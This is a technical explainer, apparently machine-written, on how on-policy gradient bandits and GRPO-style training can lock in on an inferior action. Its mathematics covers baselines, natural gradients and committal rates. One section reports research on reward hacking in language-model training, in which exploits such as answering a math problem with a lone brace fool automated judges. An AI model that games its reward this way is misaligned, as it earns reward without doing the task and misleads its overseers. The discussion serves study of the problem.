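# Lock-in of on-policy gradient bandits: when a policy commits to an inferior action or an exploit

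## How a gradient bandit learns and what it means to lock in

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. In each round, the learner picks one option from a fixed set and receives a reward. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. Each arm has a mean reward that the learner does not know, and the gap is the difference between the highest mean and the next highest. The learner's goal is to get the highest total reward over time (Albrecht and Herrmann, 2024, *Multi-Armed Bandits*, lecture slides). It therefore has to balance repeating the arms that have given high rewards so far, which risks missing a better one, against trying the others, which wastes rounds on poor arms.

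Many textbook methods keep an estimate of every arm's reward. The upper-confidence-bound method, for example, adds a bonus to the estimates of arms it has rarely tried, so it eventually tries them again. A gradient bandit instead keeps one adjustable number per arm, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities, draws an arm, and adjusts the logits according to the reward. Because it has no reward estimates and no bonus for neglected arms, its policy (the set of probabilities) can lock in, which means that it settles on an inferior arm and hardly ever draws the better one. The bandit then has almost no chance to learn that the other arm is better. Updates of the same family now train language models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large reasoning model trained with one.

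### One update, worked through

The softmax function turns logits θ into probabilities π:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 in its demonstrations. Suppose a policy for these arms draws the best arm 10% of the time, the middle arm 60% and the worst arm 30%. Sampling is on-policy, meaning that the learner draws arms with these probabilities and learns only from those draws.

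The plain softmax gradient is the ordinary policy gradient computed from a single draw. *Small steps no more* (2025) writes it as two cases. If the learner draws arm a and receives reward R, then with learning rate η

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,R$$

and for every other arm b

$$\theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) - \eta\,\pi(b)\,R$$

If the learner draws the middle arm and η is 1, the middle arm's logit rises by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The best arm's logit falls by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and the worst arm's by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After the softmax, the middle arm's probability rises from 60% to 70.2%, while the worst arm's falls from 30% to 21.5% and the best arm's from 10% to 8.2%.

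The best arm's logit fell by 0.07 although the learner found out nothing about that arm. The update depends only on the arm's probability and on the reward of the arm that the learner drew, so the logit would have fallen by the same amount had the best arm been worth 100 instead of 1. The next draw comes from the new policy, which is less likely to correct the mistake. Chung and colleagues attribute a vicious cycle to this coupling of sampling and updating. They prove that the policy converges in probability to the best one if every arm has a large enough chance of being drawn at each step, however unlikely the arm is under the current policy.

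### Baselines and the natural gradient

The learner usually subtracts a baseline b from the reward before updating, so the difference R − b, called the advantage, replaces R in both formulas. Albrecht and Herrmann use the running average of past rewards as the baseline. Another common choice is the policy's current expected reward, which in the example is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.52.

A baseline can flip the sign of an update. A positive advantage raises the sampled arm's logit and lowers all the others, while a negative advantage does the reverse, raising the other logits regardless of their arms' rewards. With a baseline of 0.9, drawing the middle arm gives an advantage of −0.2, which raises the best arm's logit by 0.02 and the worst arm's by 0.06, because the worst arm was three times as probable as the best.

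(These signs hold for logits. Probabilities depend on all the logits at once, and an unsampled arm can gain probability after a positive advantage if the sampled arm was rare and a third arm was dominant. When the sampled arm is already the most probable one, a positive advantage lowers the probability of every other arm.)

A baseline does not change the average update, provided the baseline does not depend on which arm the learner draws. The changes it adds to any one logit sum to zero when each draw is weighted by its probability. The table shows this for the best arm's logit, again with η = 1.

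| Arm drawn | Chance | No baseline | Baseline 0.52 | Baseline 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10% | +0.900 | +0.432 | +0.090 |
| Middle | 60% | −0.070 | −0.018 | +0.020 |
| Worst | 30% | 0 | +0.052 | +0.090 |
| Weighted average | | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.048 |

On average, the gradient favours the best arm in all three columns. But in the first two columns the most likely draw, the middle arm, pushes the best arm down, and without a baseline the whole positive average comes from the one draw in ten that hits the best arm. A run that happens not to draw the best arm drifts the wrong way, so we can't tell from the expected gradient alone whether lock-in happens. Chung and colleagues show that knowing the gradient's variance isn't enough either. They compare baselines that give equally noisy gradients and get visibly different behaviour, with low baselines making the policy commit early and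 high ones keeping it spread out.

The natural gradient, a popular variant, divides the sampled arm's step by its probability and leaves the other logits alone:

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\frac{R-b}{\pi(a)}$$

The difference matters most when the policy is almost certain to choose one arm. For an arm with probability 0.99, the plain update multiplies the advantage by 0.01, while the natural gradient multiplies it by about 1.01. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this difference with the committal rate, which is how fast, as a power of time, an arm's probability approaches one if the learner samples only that arm.

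### Groups of responses

Language-model training seldom works from one draw at a time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others. The advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In a group of eight with a single success worth 1 and seven failures worth 0, the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

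In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive the core of GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, as the ordinary policy gradient with the group mean as a baseline. They also show that if the reward arrives only at the end, every token of a response receives the same advantage. They consider this a defect because the update does not distinguish a decisive reasoning step from filler. But it makes the bandit picture more apt, because the reward raises or lowers the probability of a whole response as a unit, as it would for an arm.

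The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If all G rewards are equal, each advantage is zero and the group produces no update, whether all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong. In the bandit without a baseline, by contrast, every draw of a rewarded arm makes that arm more likely to be drawn again. GRPO can learn that another response is better only if that response appears in a group and earns a different reward from others in the group. A response type with a probability of 0.1% appears in less than 1% of groups of eight.

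Equal-reward groups are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of 800 logged groups of four, all from one training run of a GRPO variant, carried no signal. If every prompt had a success rate of one half, the expected share would be 12.5%. The share is higher partly because prompts differ in difficulty, and a prompt that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails yields equal rewards almost every time. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42% to 50%. The filter makes better use of each batch, but it gives the policy no information about responses the policy never samples.

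"No update" applies only to the reward signal from that one group. Other prompts in the batch still change the network's shared weights, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model can too, if the training run includes one.

### The chance of drawing one arm forever

Suppose rewards are fixed and the learner has drawn arm a in every round so far. The logits then follow a determined path, and so does π_t(a), the probability of drawing a again in round t. The chance of drawing a in every one of the first T rounds is the product of these probabilities, and the chance of drawing it forever is the infinite product:

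$$P(\text{arm } a \text{ forever}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} \pi_t(a)$$

Each factor is below one, so the product keeps shrinking. The combined probability of all the other arms is u_t = 1 − π_t(a), and the product has a positive limit exactly when the sum of the u_t is finite.

Mei and colleagues include a short proof of this classical fact. The logarithm of 1 − u_t is less than −u_t, so the product is at most e to the power of minus the sum, and it is zero when the sum is infinite. Conversely, if the sum is finite, u_t eventually stays below one half, where the logarithm is at least −2u_t. The product from that round on is therefore positive. Only finitely many factors come before it, all positive, so the whole product is positive too.

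Two policies can both approach certainty about one arm but differ in whether they are sure to draw another. In the first, the other arms' total probability in round t is 1/(t+1), which falls like 1/t. The chance of drawing none of them in T rounds is the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1), which equals 1/(T+1). This is about 0.1% after 1,000 rounds and keeps falling toward zero. In the second policy, the other arms' total probability is 1/(t+1)², which falls like 1/t². The chance of drawing none of them in T rounds is then (T+2)/(2T+2), which falls toward one half, so this policy has a 50% chance of never drawing another arm.

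When rewards are noisy, the probabilities themselves become random, so *Small steps no more* bases the test on an extended form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. By this lemma, with probability one, the learner draws an arm infinitely often exactly when that arm's probabilities add up to infinity.

A positive product for an inferior arm proves that the policy can get stuck on it. A product of zero proves only that the policy will draw some other arm again, and with three or more arms, that arm might also be inferior. Proving that the policy converges to the best arm takes further argument.

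### Permanent and finite-horizon lock-in

Permanent lock-in means that the policy has a positive probability of converging to an inferior arm and never leaving it. Finite-horizon lock-in means that the policy is still on the inferior arm when training ends, although it would eventually leave if training continued.

An algorithm can be certain to leave an inferior arm eventually and still be very likely to stay on it for an entire practical run. Suppose a policy starts 99% sure of an inferior arm and, as long as it has drawn only that arm, gives all the others a combined probability of 0.01/t in round t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the policy is certain to draw another arm at some point. Yet the chance that it has not done so is still about 93% after 1,000 rounds. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) last 300 steps of 256 responses, or 76,800 draws,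 after which the chance would be about 89%. It falls below one half only after about 10³⁰ rounds. A theorem about the limit therefore holds for this policy but is almost no help in predicting what it does in a run of practical length.

### Incumbents and exploits

For a language model, an arm stands for a type of response. The incumbent is the type that currently makes up most of the policy's samples, typically an honest attempt at the task. An exploit is a type that earns reward without doing the task. Lyu and colleagues trained models against automated judges, some of which accept a single opening brace as a correct answer to a math problem.

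*SimHack* (2026), a method for forecasting when such behaviour appears, builds on the same translation. It represents a model's behaviours by initial logits plus offsets that training adds, and applies a softmax to get their probabilities. Unlike a textbook bandit, it also lets results on one prompt shift behaviour on others. The main weakness of the bandit analogy is that a real network does not have a separate parameter for each behaviour, so training can make a response type more likely even if the policy never samples it, by reinforcing something related.

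The basic constraint still applies. Lyu and colleagues assume that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it, and that the pattern tends to grow if the judge accepts it more often than the average response sampled alongside it. An exploit therefore has to succeed more often than the incumbent. One of their judges accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems. Their starting model solved about 17% of the problems in the hard pool and 76% in the easy pool, so the brace is the better arm on a typical hard problem but the worse one on a typical easy problem.

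"Better" in that sentence means better under the reward that the policy trains on, which may well differ from what the designer wants. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes reward hacking as an inversion of value, in which one policy beats another under the trained reward but loses to it under the true reward. A model that keeps solving problems honestly until the run ends, and never finds the brace, is therefore a case of finite-horizon lock-in on an inferior arm, though its designer should prefer that arm. But lock-in protects whichever behaviour is the incumbent, including an exploit once it has taken over the policy's samples.

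## Two simple bandits that can settle on the worse arm forever

Engineers knew about permanent lock-in by the 1970s, from a rule that is simpler than a softmax policy. The linear reward-inaction rule comes from the theory of learning automata, which studies machines that adjust the probabilities of their own actions. It has no logits and works on the probabilities directly. Suppose each arm either pays 1 or pays nothing, arm A pays more often than arm B, and x is the probability of drawing A. With a step γ between 0 and 1, the rule is

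$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \gamma(1-x) & \text{if the learner draws A and A pays} \\ x - \gamma x & \text{if the learner draws B and B pays} \\ x & \text{if the arm pays nothing.} \end{cases}$$

At x = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, a reward from A raises x to 0.55 and a reward from B lowers it to 0.45. A failure leaves x unchanged, which is why the name includes "inaction". *REINFORCE Algorithms*, part of a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, lists the rule as a special case of REINFORCE, the family that also includes the plain softmax gradient.

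*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) describes the rule as a way to run an investment fund with two traders. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen at random with probability equal to the share of the fund he manages. If he did well that day, they move money to him from the other trader's share, no matter how well the other trader did.

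On average, the rule moves x in the right direction. If A gives a reward with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, the expected change in x is γ(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x), which is positive as long as both arms can still be chosen. Shapiro and Narendra (1969), in *Use of Stochastic Automata for Parameter Self-Optimization with Multimodal Performance Criteria*, presented their linear scheme as optimal. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, withdrew this claim. The original argument wrongly inferred that the average of x must approach one because it rises every round and cannot exceed one. The average can level off at a lower value, so if 80% of runs end at x = 1 and 20% at x = 0, it rises to 0.8 and stays there.

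### Why a constant step can fail

Suppose the learner happens to draw B in every round from the start. Each time B pays, x shrinks by the factor 1 − γ, and each time B fails, x stays where it is. Starting from x₀, the expected value of x after n rounds of this streak is

$$x_0\,(1 - p_B\gamma)^n$$

These values form a geometric series with the finite sum x₀/(p_Bγ). So the probabilities of drawing A along the streak have a finite sum, and the streak has a positive chance of lasting forever. The success rate of A does not enter the calculation, because the learner never draws A during the streak.

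Lamberton and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the chance of permanent lock-in:

$$P(x \to 0) \ge (1-x_0)^{1/(p_B\gamma)}$$

They also prove an upper bound, which shows that the chance vanishes as the step goes to zero:

$$P(x \to 0) \le \frac{2\,p_A\,\gamma}{(p_A-p_B)(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{1}{x_0}-1\right)$$

With p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.5 and an even start (x₀ = 0.5), the probability of settling on the worse arm is at least about 6% for a step of γ = 0.5, at most about 5.4% for γ = 0.01, and at most about 0.5% for γ = 0.001. The bounds are far apart for intermediate steps. At γ = 0.1, the lower bound is about one in a million and the upper bound is 66%. This upper bound adds no information, because Lamberton and colleagues also show that the rule ends on the better arm with a probability greater than x₀, which already puts the probability of settling on the worse arm below 50%.

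Kaelbling (1996), in *Learning Automata*, likewise reports that the rule always ends with all its probability on one arm, sometimes the wrong one, and that a small enough step makes this error as rare as desired. Smaller steps also make the rule take longer to settle. Narendra and Thathachar observe that changing a scheme's parameters to speed it up almost always raises the chance of ending on the wrong arm.

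The random fluctuations in x fade out as x approaches zero, so they don't push the process away from this bad resting point, as noise often does elsewhere. Lamberton and colleagues therefore call the point a noiseless trap. The expected pull toward A also fades out there.

### Steps that shrink at the right speed

A learner that does not want to accept a small chance of failure can shrink the step over time. Lamberton and colleagues analyse steps of the form

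$$\gamma_n = \left(\frac{C}{n+C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,\; C > 0$$

and prove that the rule is certain to find the better arm from every starting point if and only if α = 1 and C ≤ 1/p_B. The same streak argument explains the boundary. After n draws of B in a row, x has shrunk by a factor of roughly e to the power of −p_B times the sum of the steps so far. With α = 1 that sum grows like C ln n, so x falls like n to the power of −Cp_B. Its total over all rounds is infinite when Cp_B is at most 1 and finite when it is larger. With α below 1, the steps add up faster, x falls faster than any power of n, and the streak can last forever.

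(Lamberton and colleagues need a longer argument to show that x cannot drift to zero between draws of A, and they leave a narrow band of step sequences near the boundary undecided.)

The condition depends on the worse arm's success rate, which is unknown in advance. If B succeeds half the time, C can be as large as 2, but if B succeeds 90% of the time, C has to stay below about 1.11. C = 1, which gives steps of 1/(n+1), is safe for every success rate but can be very slow. If x followed its expected change exactly, the probability of B would fall like n to the power of −(p_A − p_B). With success rates that differ by 0.1, a million rounds would cut that probability only about fourfold.

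When C is between 1/p_A and 1/p_B, a run has a positive chance of drawing the better arm, A, forever and no chance of drawing B forever. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, this range is 1.25 to 2. The rule can then commit quickly to A, but the learner would need to know something about the success rates to choose C in this range.

Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2015), in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, point out that regret, the total loss, grows in proportion to the number of rounds for any rule with a positive chance of permanent lock-in. A stuck run loses p_A − p_B per round on average. If the chance of getting stuck is 6% and the difference is 0.3, stuck runs add about 0.018 per round to the average loss over all runs, for as long as the learner keeps playing.

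They study an on-policy remedy in which the rule also learns from failures. When an arm gives no reward, the penalized rule multiplies that arm's probability by 1 − γρ, where ρ is a second step size, and adds the difference to the other arm's probability. During a streak of B draws, each failure now adds γρ(1 − x) to the probability of A, and this amount does not vanish as x approaches zero. If γ shrinks like n^(−α) and ρ like n^(−β), the rule is certain to find the better arm whenever 0 < β ≤ α and α + β ≤ 1, whatever the success rates.

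With both powers at one half, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds n, as long as B's success rate stays a fixed distance below one. A worse arm that almost never fails is rarely penalized, so the algorithm moves away from it slowly. To handle this case, Gadat and colleagues add a small penalty even after a win and prove a regret bound of 31.1√(2n) for every pair of success rates. Their simulations suggest the true figure is nearer 0.9√n.

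### The natural gradient with rewards 1 and 0

Let θ be the logit of the better arm minus the logit of the worse arm, so that x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When B gives a reward, the reward-inaction rule with a constant step lowers θ by at least −ln(1 − γ), however close to zero x already is. The natural gradient does the same with some baselines, and Chung and colleagues prove that it can fail for the same reason.

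Their example has two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. The natural gradient with step η and baseline b changes θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta + \eta\,\dfrac{1-b}{x} & \text{if the learner draws the better arm} \\[2mm] \theta + \eta\,\dfrac{b}{1-x} & \text{if the learner draws the worse arm} \end{cases}$$

Proposition 1 of Chung and colleagues is about a fixed negative baseline. Setting b = −1 with rewards 1 and 0 gives the same updates as using no baseline with rewards 2 and 1, so the example also covers an ordinary bandit in which both arms give positive rewards and the learner uses no baseline.

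With b negative, each draw of the worse arm lowers θ by η|b|/(1 − x), which is at least η|b|. Write c for η|b|. After t draws of the worse arm in a row, θ is at most θ₀ − ct, and because x is always smaller than e^θ,

$$x_t \le e^{\theta_0 - ct}$$

The right-hand side is again a geometric series with a finite sum, so the learner has a positive chance of drawing the worse arm forever. If θ₀ is above zero, a finite run of bad draws can first bring θ below zero, and the same argument applies from there.

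Chung and colleagues also give a formula for how large the chance is when θ₀ is not positive:

$$P(\text{worse arm forever}) \ge (1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0-c})^{1/c}$$

For a starting logit of −1, a step of 0.5 and a baseline of −1, this is 0.632 × 0.604, or about 0.38. Multiplying the probabilities directly gives about 0.48, so the learner has a 48% chance of never drawing the better arm, which starts with a probability of 27%. The worse arm starts at 73%, and its probability rises to 84%, 91%, 94% and 97% as long as the learner draws nothing else. The product of these five probabilities is already 0.51, and all later rounds together lower it by less than 0.03.

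The formula needs a small correction. Its proof bounds a sum that starts at round 1 by an integral that also starts at 1, but the function is decreasing, so the integral is smaller than the sum. With θ₀ = −6 and c = 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.9754, which is above the actual probability of 0.9743. Starting the integral at 0 gives a valid lower bound of (1 − e^(θ₀))^(1 + 1/c), which is 0.25 in the worked example. This bound is still positive, so the proposition's conclusion stands.

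A lucky early draw has just as strong an effect in the other direction. If the learner draws the better arm in the first round of the worked example, θ rises by 0.5 × 2/0.269 = 3.7, and the better arm's probability jumps from 27% to 94%. The outcome of the run therefore depends heavily on the first few draws.

Chung and colleagues also ran this bandit 100 times for each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1 and 200 rounds per run. The policy ended on the worse arm in 5% of runs with the smallest step, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner, which is the same trade-off between speed and accuracy that the automata researchers had found.

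### Committal and non-committal baselines

With a low baseline, most advantages are positive, so the learner reinforces almost any arm it draws. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, and the resulting non-committal behaviour makes the policy less likely to get stuck on a worse arm but often slows learning.

The usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to reduce the variance of the updates, but the two-armed example shows why equally noisy baselines can behave so differently. There, the baseline with the least variance is b* = 1 − x. With this baseline, both draws raise θ by exactly η and there is no noise at all. Now shift the baseline to b* + ε. The variance becomes

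$$\frac{\eta^2\varepsilon^2}{x(1-x)}$$

which is the same for ε and −ε. At x = 0.5, shifts of −1.5 and +1.5 give baselines of −1 and 2, with these changes to θ:

| Arm drawn | Chance | Baseline −1 | Baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50% | +4η | −2η |
| Worse | 50% | −2η | +4η |
| Average | | +η | +η |

Both baselines produce the same possible changes to the policy, with the same mean and variance. They differ only in which draw causes which change. With a baseline of −1, drawing the worse arm makes the learner more likely to draw it again, whereas with a baseline of 2 it makes the learner more likely to draw the better arm.

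By Proposition 2, if ε is below −1, the policy has a positive chance of settling on the worse arm in the long run. If ε is between −1 and 1, the policy converges in probability to the better arm. If ε is 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any given level, so the probability of choosing the better arm gets arbitrarily close to 1, but Chung and colleagues do not prove that it stays close to 1.

The threshold at −1 comes from the change in θ after a draw of the worse arm, which is η(1 + ε/(1 − x)). When x is close to zero, this is about η(1 + ε). If ε is below −1, every such draw lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, and the argument from Proposition 1 applies. If ε is −0.5, the change is positive whenever x is below one half, so even a draw of the worse arm helps the policy escape.

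With ε = −0.5, the policy still has large setbacks as it converges. When it picks the better arm with probability 0.99, a single draw of the worse arm lowers θ by 49η, which can make the better arm much less likely. But the policy then recovers and has another chance to draw only the better arm from then on. Each attempt has a positive chance of success and the number of attempts is unlimited, so one eventually succeeds.

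With ε = +0.5, by contrast, either draw raises θ once x exceeds one half, so θ never falls after that. At exactly ε = −1, Chung and colleagues saw runs that seemed stuck near the worse arm, but they could not prove that these runs stay there.

### Three arms and the cost of low variance

In the two-armed example, the minimum-variance baseline is also safe. Chung and colleagues use their bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 to show that this is a coincidence. When all three arms start with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.57. This is below 0.7, so drawing the middle arm gives a positive advantage and makes that arm more likely.

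More draws of the middle arm make the problem worse. As its probability approaches 1, almost all the variance comes from the rare arms, because the natural gradient divides by their small probabilities. The minimum-variance baseline therefore depends mostly on the rare arms' rewards and falls toward their average, 0.5. The middle arm's advantage grows from 0.13 toward 0.2, so each draw of it raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. The learner thus has a positive chance of drawing the middle arm forever.

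A baseline between 0.7 and 1, which Chung and colleagues call a gap baseline, makes the policy converge to the best arm with probability one, although its updates are noisier. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, every draw of the best arm raises its logit, and every draw of another arm lowers that arm's logit. The best arm's probability therefore never falls below its starting value, and the learner keeps drawing it. The proof assumes fixed rewards, and placing a baseline between the two highest rewards requires most of the information the learner is supposed to acquire. The example is mainly useful as evidence that lower variance doesn't always make learning safer.

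Their simulations of this bandit show how much the starting policy matters. When the starting probabilities were 0.6% for the best arm, 12% for the middle arm and 88% for the worst, some of the 40 runs with the minimum-variance baseline failed. Many failed when that baseline was lowered by 0.5, but runs with it raised by 0.5 reliably found the best arm. When all arms started with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline did very well. Chung and colleagues prove that it has a positive chance of failure from that start, but such a chance can be too small to show up in 40 runs.

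The pattern partly carries over to tasks with many states. Chung and colleagues trained a natural-gradient agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With low baselines, the policy lost its randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, the agent reached no goal within the time limit. With high baselines, it earned more reward, but its policy did not fully converge.

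The results for the plain gradient in the same rooms were less clear. Raising or lowering the baseline by equal amounts made little difference at first. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the higher baselines kept the policy more random but reduced its reward, so a baseline that prevents early commitment can also keep the policy from committing to good actions.

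### Sampling every arm often enough

All these failures need a policy that stops drawing the better arm. A learner can prevent this by drawing arms from a separate sampling distribution μ that keeps every arm likely enough. To keep the average update unchanged, it divides the sampled arm's advantage by the probability under μ that it actually used, a correction known as importance sampling:

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\frac{R-b}{\mu(a)}$$

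Chung and colleagues prove (Proposition 3) that the policy converges in probability to the best arm if t × m_t² goes to infinity, where m_t is the smallest probability that μ gives to any arm in round t. This holds for any number of arms, noisy but bounded rewards and any bounded baseline, provided there is a single best arm.

The condition comes from comparing drift with noise. Under μ, the logit of an arm with mean reward r rises by η(r − b) per round on average. The baseline b cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, so the best arm's lead over any other arm grows in proportion to t. A single update can be as large as 1/m_t, so the accumulated noise is on the order of √t/m_t. The lead outgrows the noise exactly when t × m_t² goes to infinity.

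A constant floor of 1% on each arm's probability meets the condition, as does a floor that shrinks like t^(−1/4). A floor that shrinks like t^(−1/2) narrowly fails it. In the two-armed example with a negative baseline, on-policy sampling can make the better arm's probability fall exponentially, which is far too fast to meet the condition.

A simple way to build such a floor is to mix the current policy with equal probabilities for all arms, as the classic bandit algorithm EXP3 does. Chung and colleagues compare the variance of this approach with that of on-policy updates. Mixing adds variance when the policy is still close to uniform but greatly reduces it when the policy is nearly certain, which is when lock-in happens.

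This protection reduces reward because the learner has to keep drawing arms even when there is good evidence that they are inferior. With a 1% floor, it loses a fixed amount of reward per round forever. With a shrinking floor, the reward lost per round goes to zero, but the condition forces the total lost to grow faster than √t.

### Smaller steps near certainty

A learner can also stay on-policy and make its updates smaller as it becomes certain, which happens automatically without the natural gradient's division. Chung and colleagues prove that the plain gradient on two arms converges in probability to the better arm with any bounded baseline, provided the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. In their experiments with a negative baseline, however, the plain gradient could stay near the worse arm for an entire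 run.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) keeps the natural gradient but changes the baseline to the policy's expected reward, called the value baseline. Suppose the policy for the three-arm bandit gives the middle arm 99% probability and the worst arm almost all of the remaining 1%. Without a baseline, drawing the middle arm raises its logit by 0.7η/0.99, or about 0.71η. The value baseline subtracts the expected reward of about 0.693 from the 0.7, so the same draw raises the logit by only about 0.007η.

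In general, let u be the total probability of all arms except the dominant one. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the dominant arm's advantage is at most u. Each repeated draw therefore raises its logit by only about ηu, and u falls no faster than 1/t. Because the sum of 1/t is infinite, the streak is certain to end. Without the baseline, u would fall exponentially, and the streak could last forever. In Mei and colleagues' terms, the baseline lowers the committal rate from infinity to one.

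The value baseline can also reverse the direction of the update. In the same bandit, the policy's expected reward exceeds 0.7 once the best arm has more than 70% of the probability not on the middle arm. Each draw of the middle arm then lowers that arm's probability. If the learner receives exact mean rewards, no update reduces the policy's expected reward, even with a constant step size.

Noisy rewards need more care, because a good arm can pay badly on one draw and lose probability that it should have gained. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* handles this with a step that depends on the sampled arm a:

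$$\eta_t = \frac{\pi_t(a)\,|r(a) - v_t|}{8R_{\max}^2}$$

Here r(a) is the arm's mean reward, v_t is the policy's expected reward and R_max is the largest possible magnitude of a reward. The factor π_t(a) cancels the division by π_t(a) in the natural gradient, so sampling a rare arm no longer causes an enormous jump. The other factor shrinks the step when r(a) is close to v_t, and the steps fall roughly like 1/t as the policy converges.

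With these steps, the policy converges to the best arm with probability one from any starting point and for any number of arms, and its expected shortfall in reward falls at a rate of 1/t. Convergence depends on how fast the policy commits when it keeps drawing the same arm. Lower variance cannot explain it, because the variance of the natural-gradient estimate grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without the value baseline.

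The theorem's baseline and step both use the true mean rewards, which a bandit learner does not know. The paper leaves open what happens when these are estimated. The group mean that GRPO subtracts is such an estimate, computed from a handful of responses, so the theorem does not cover it.

The 1/t rate also omits a constant factor that depends on the lowest probability the best arm reaches during the run. A simulation in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows how much this can matter. Of its 20 arms, the best has a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The best arm gives a reward of either −2.03 or 3.97 with equal chance, and the policy starts with 88% probability on the second-best arm. The expected reward quickly rose to about 0.95 and stayed there for roughly 8 million rounds before the policy moved to the best arm, so a run of one million rounds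 would have ended in finite-horizon lock-in.

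## Which update rules can lock in permanently when there are many arms

The failures in two-armed bandits all come from a streak of draws from the worse arm. Mei and colleagues turn this into a test for any update rule and any number of arms. In an on-policy run, the policy determines the draws and the draws change the policy, so it is hard to analyse either alone. They avoid this problem by supposing that the learner draws the same arm in every round. If rewards are fixed, this fully determines how the policy changes, and the test depends only on how fast the probability of drawing that arm approaches 1.

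### The committal rate

Let π_t(a) be the probability of arm a in round t when the learner has drawn a in every earlier round. Mei and colleagues define the committal rate of an update rule on arm a as the least upper bound of the powers α ≥ 0 for which some constant C satisfies

$$1-\pi_t(a) \le \frac{C}{t^{\alpha}} \quad \text{in every round } t$$

We multiply the other arms' total probability by a power of t and look for the largest power for which the product stays bounded. This power can depend on the rewards and the starting policy as well as the update rule.

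If a policy commits exponentially fast, so that the other arms' total probability is e^(−t), its committal rate is infinite. With α = 5, the product t⁵e^(−t) rises to about 21 at t = 5 and then falls toward zero. A larger α makes the peak later and higher, but the product still falls toward zero for every α. If a policy always leaves the other arms at least 20%, its committal rate is 0, because t^α × 0.2 grows without limit for every α above zero. A policy that leaves the other arms 1/(t+1) has a rate of 1, and one that leaves them 1/(t+1)² has a rate of 2.

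Mei and colleagues' main theorem is that an update rule cannot be certain to find the best arm if its committal rate is above 1 on any inferior arm that starts with positive probability. To prove this, let α be a number between 1 and the committal rate. If the learner draws the inferior arm a in every round, the other arms' total probability in round t is at most C/t^α for some constant C. These probabilities sum to at most Cα/(α − 1), which is finite, so the infinite product of the π_t(a) is positive. This product is the probability that the learner draws a forever, in which case the policy converges to a.

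### The natural gradient without a baseline

Mei and colleagues apply the test to the natural gradient with no baseline and fixed rewards, all above 0 and at most 1. If the learner can compute the gradient exactly, each round adds ηr(a) to the logit of each arm a, so the best arm's lead over the runner-up grows by η times the difference between their rewards. The shortfall in expected reward then shrinks exponentially, whereas with the exact plain gradient it shrinks only like 1/t.

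With one draw per round, only the sampled arm's logit rises. It rises by ηr(a)/π(a), which is at least ηr(a) however certain the policy already is. After t − 1 draws of arm a and nothing else,

$$1-\pi_t(a) \;\le\; \frac{1-\pi_1(a)}{\pi_1(a)}\; e^{-\eta\, r(a)(t-1)}$$

This is exponential decay, so the committal rate is infinite on every arm, good or bad. Theorem 3 in the paper states that each arm has a positive probability of taking over the policy completely. The proof also gives an explicit lower bound:

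$$P(\text{arm } a \text{ forever}) \;\ge\; \exp\left(-\frac{e^{\eta r(a)}}{\eta r(a)}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_1(a)}{\pi_1(a)}\right)$$

For the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% and a step of 1, the bound for the middle arm is about 15%. Multiplying the probabilities directly gives 42%. (The worst arm's reward of zero breaks the paper's assumption, but it never enters this calculation.)

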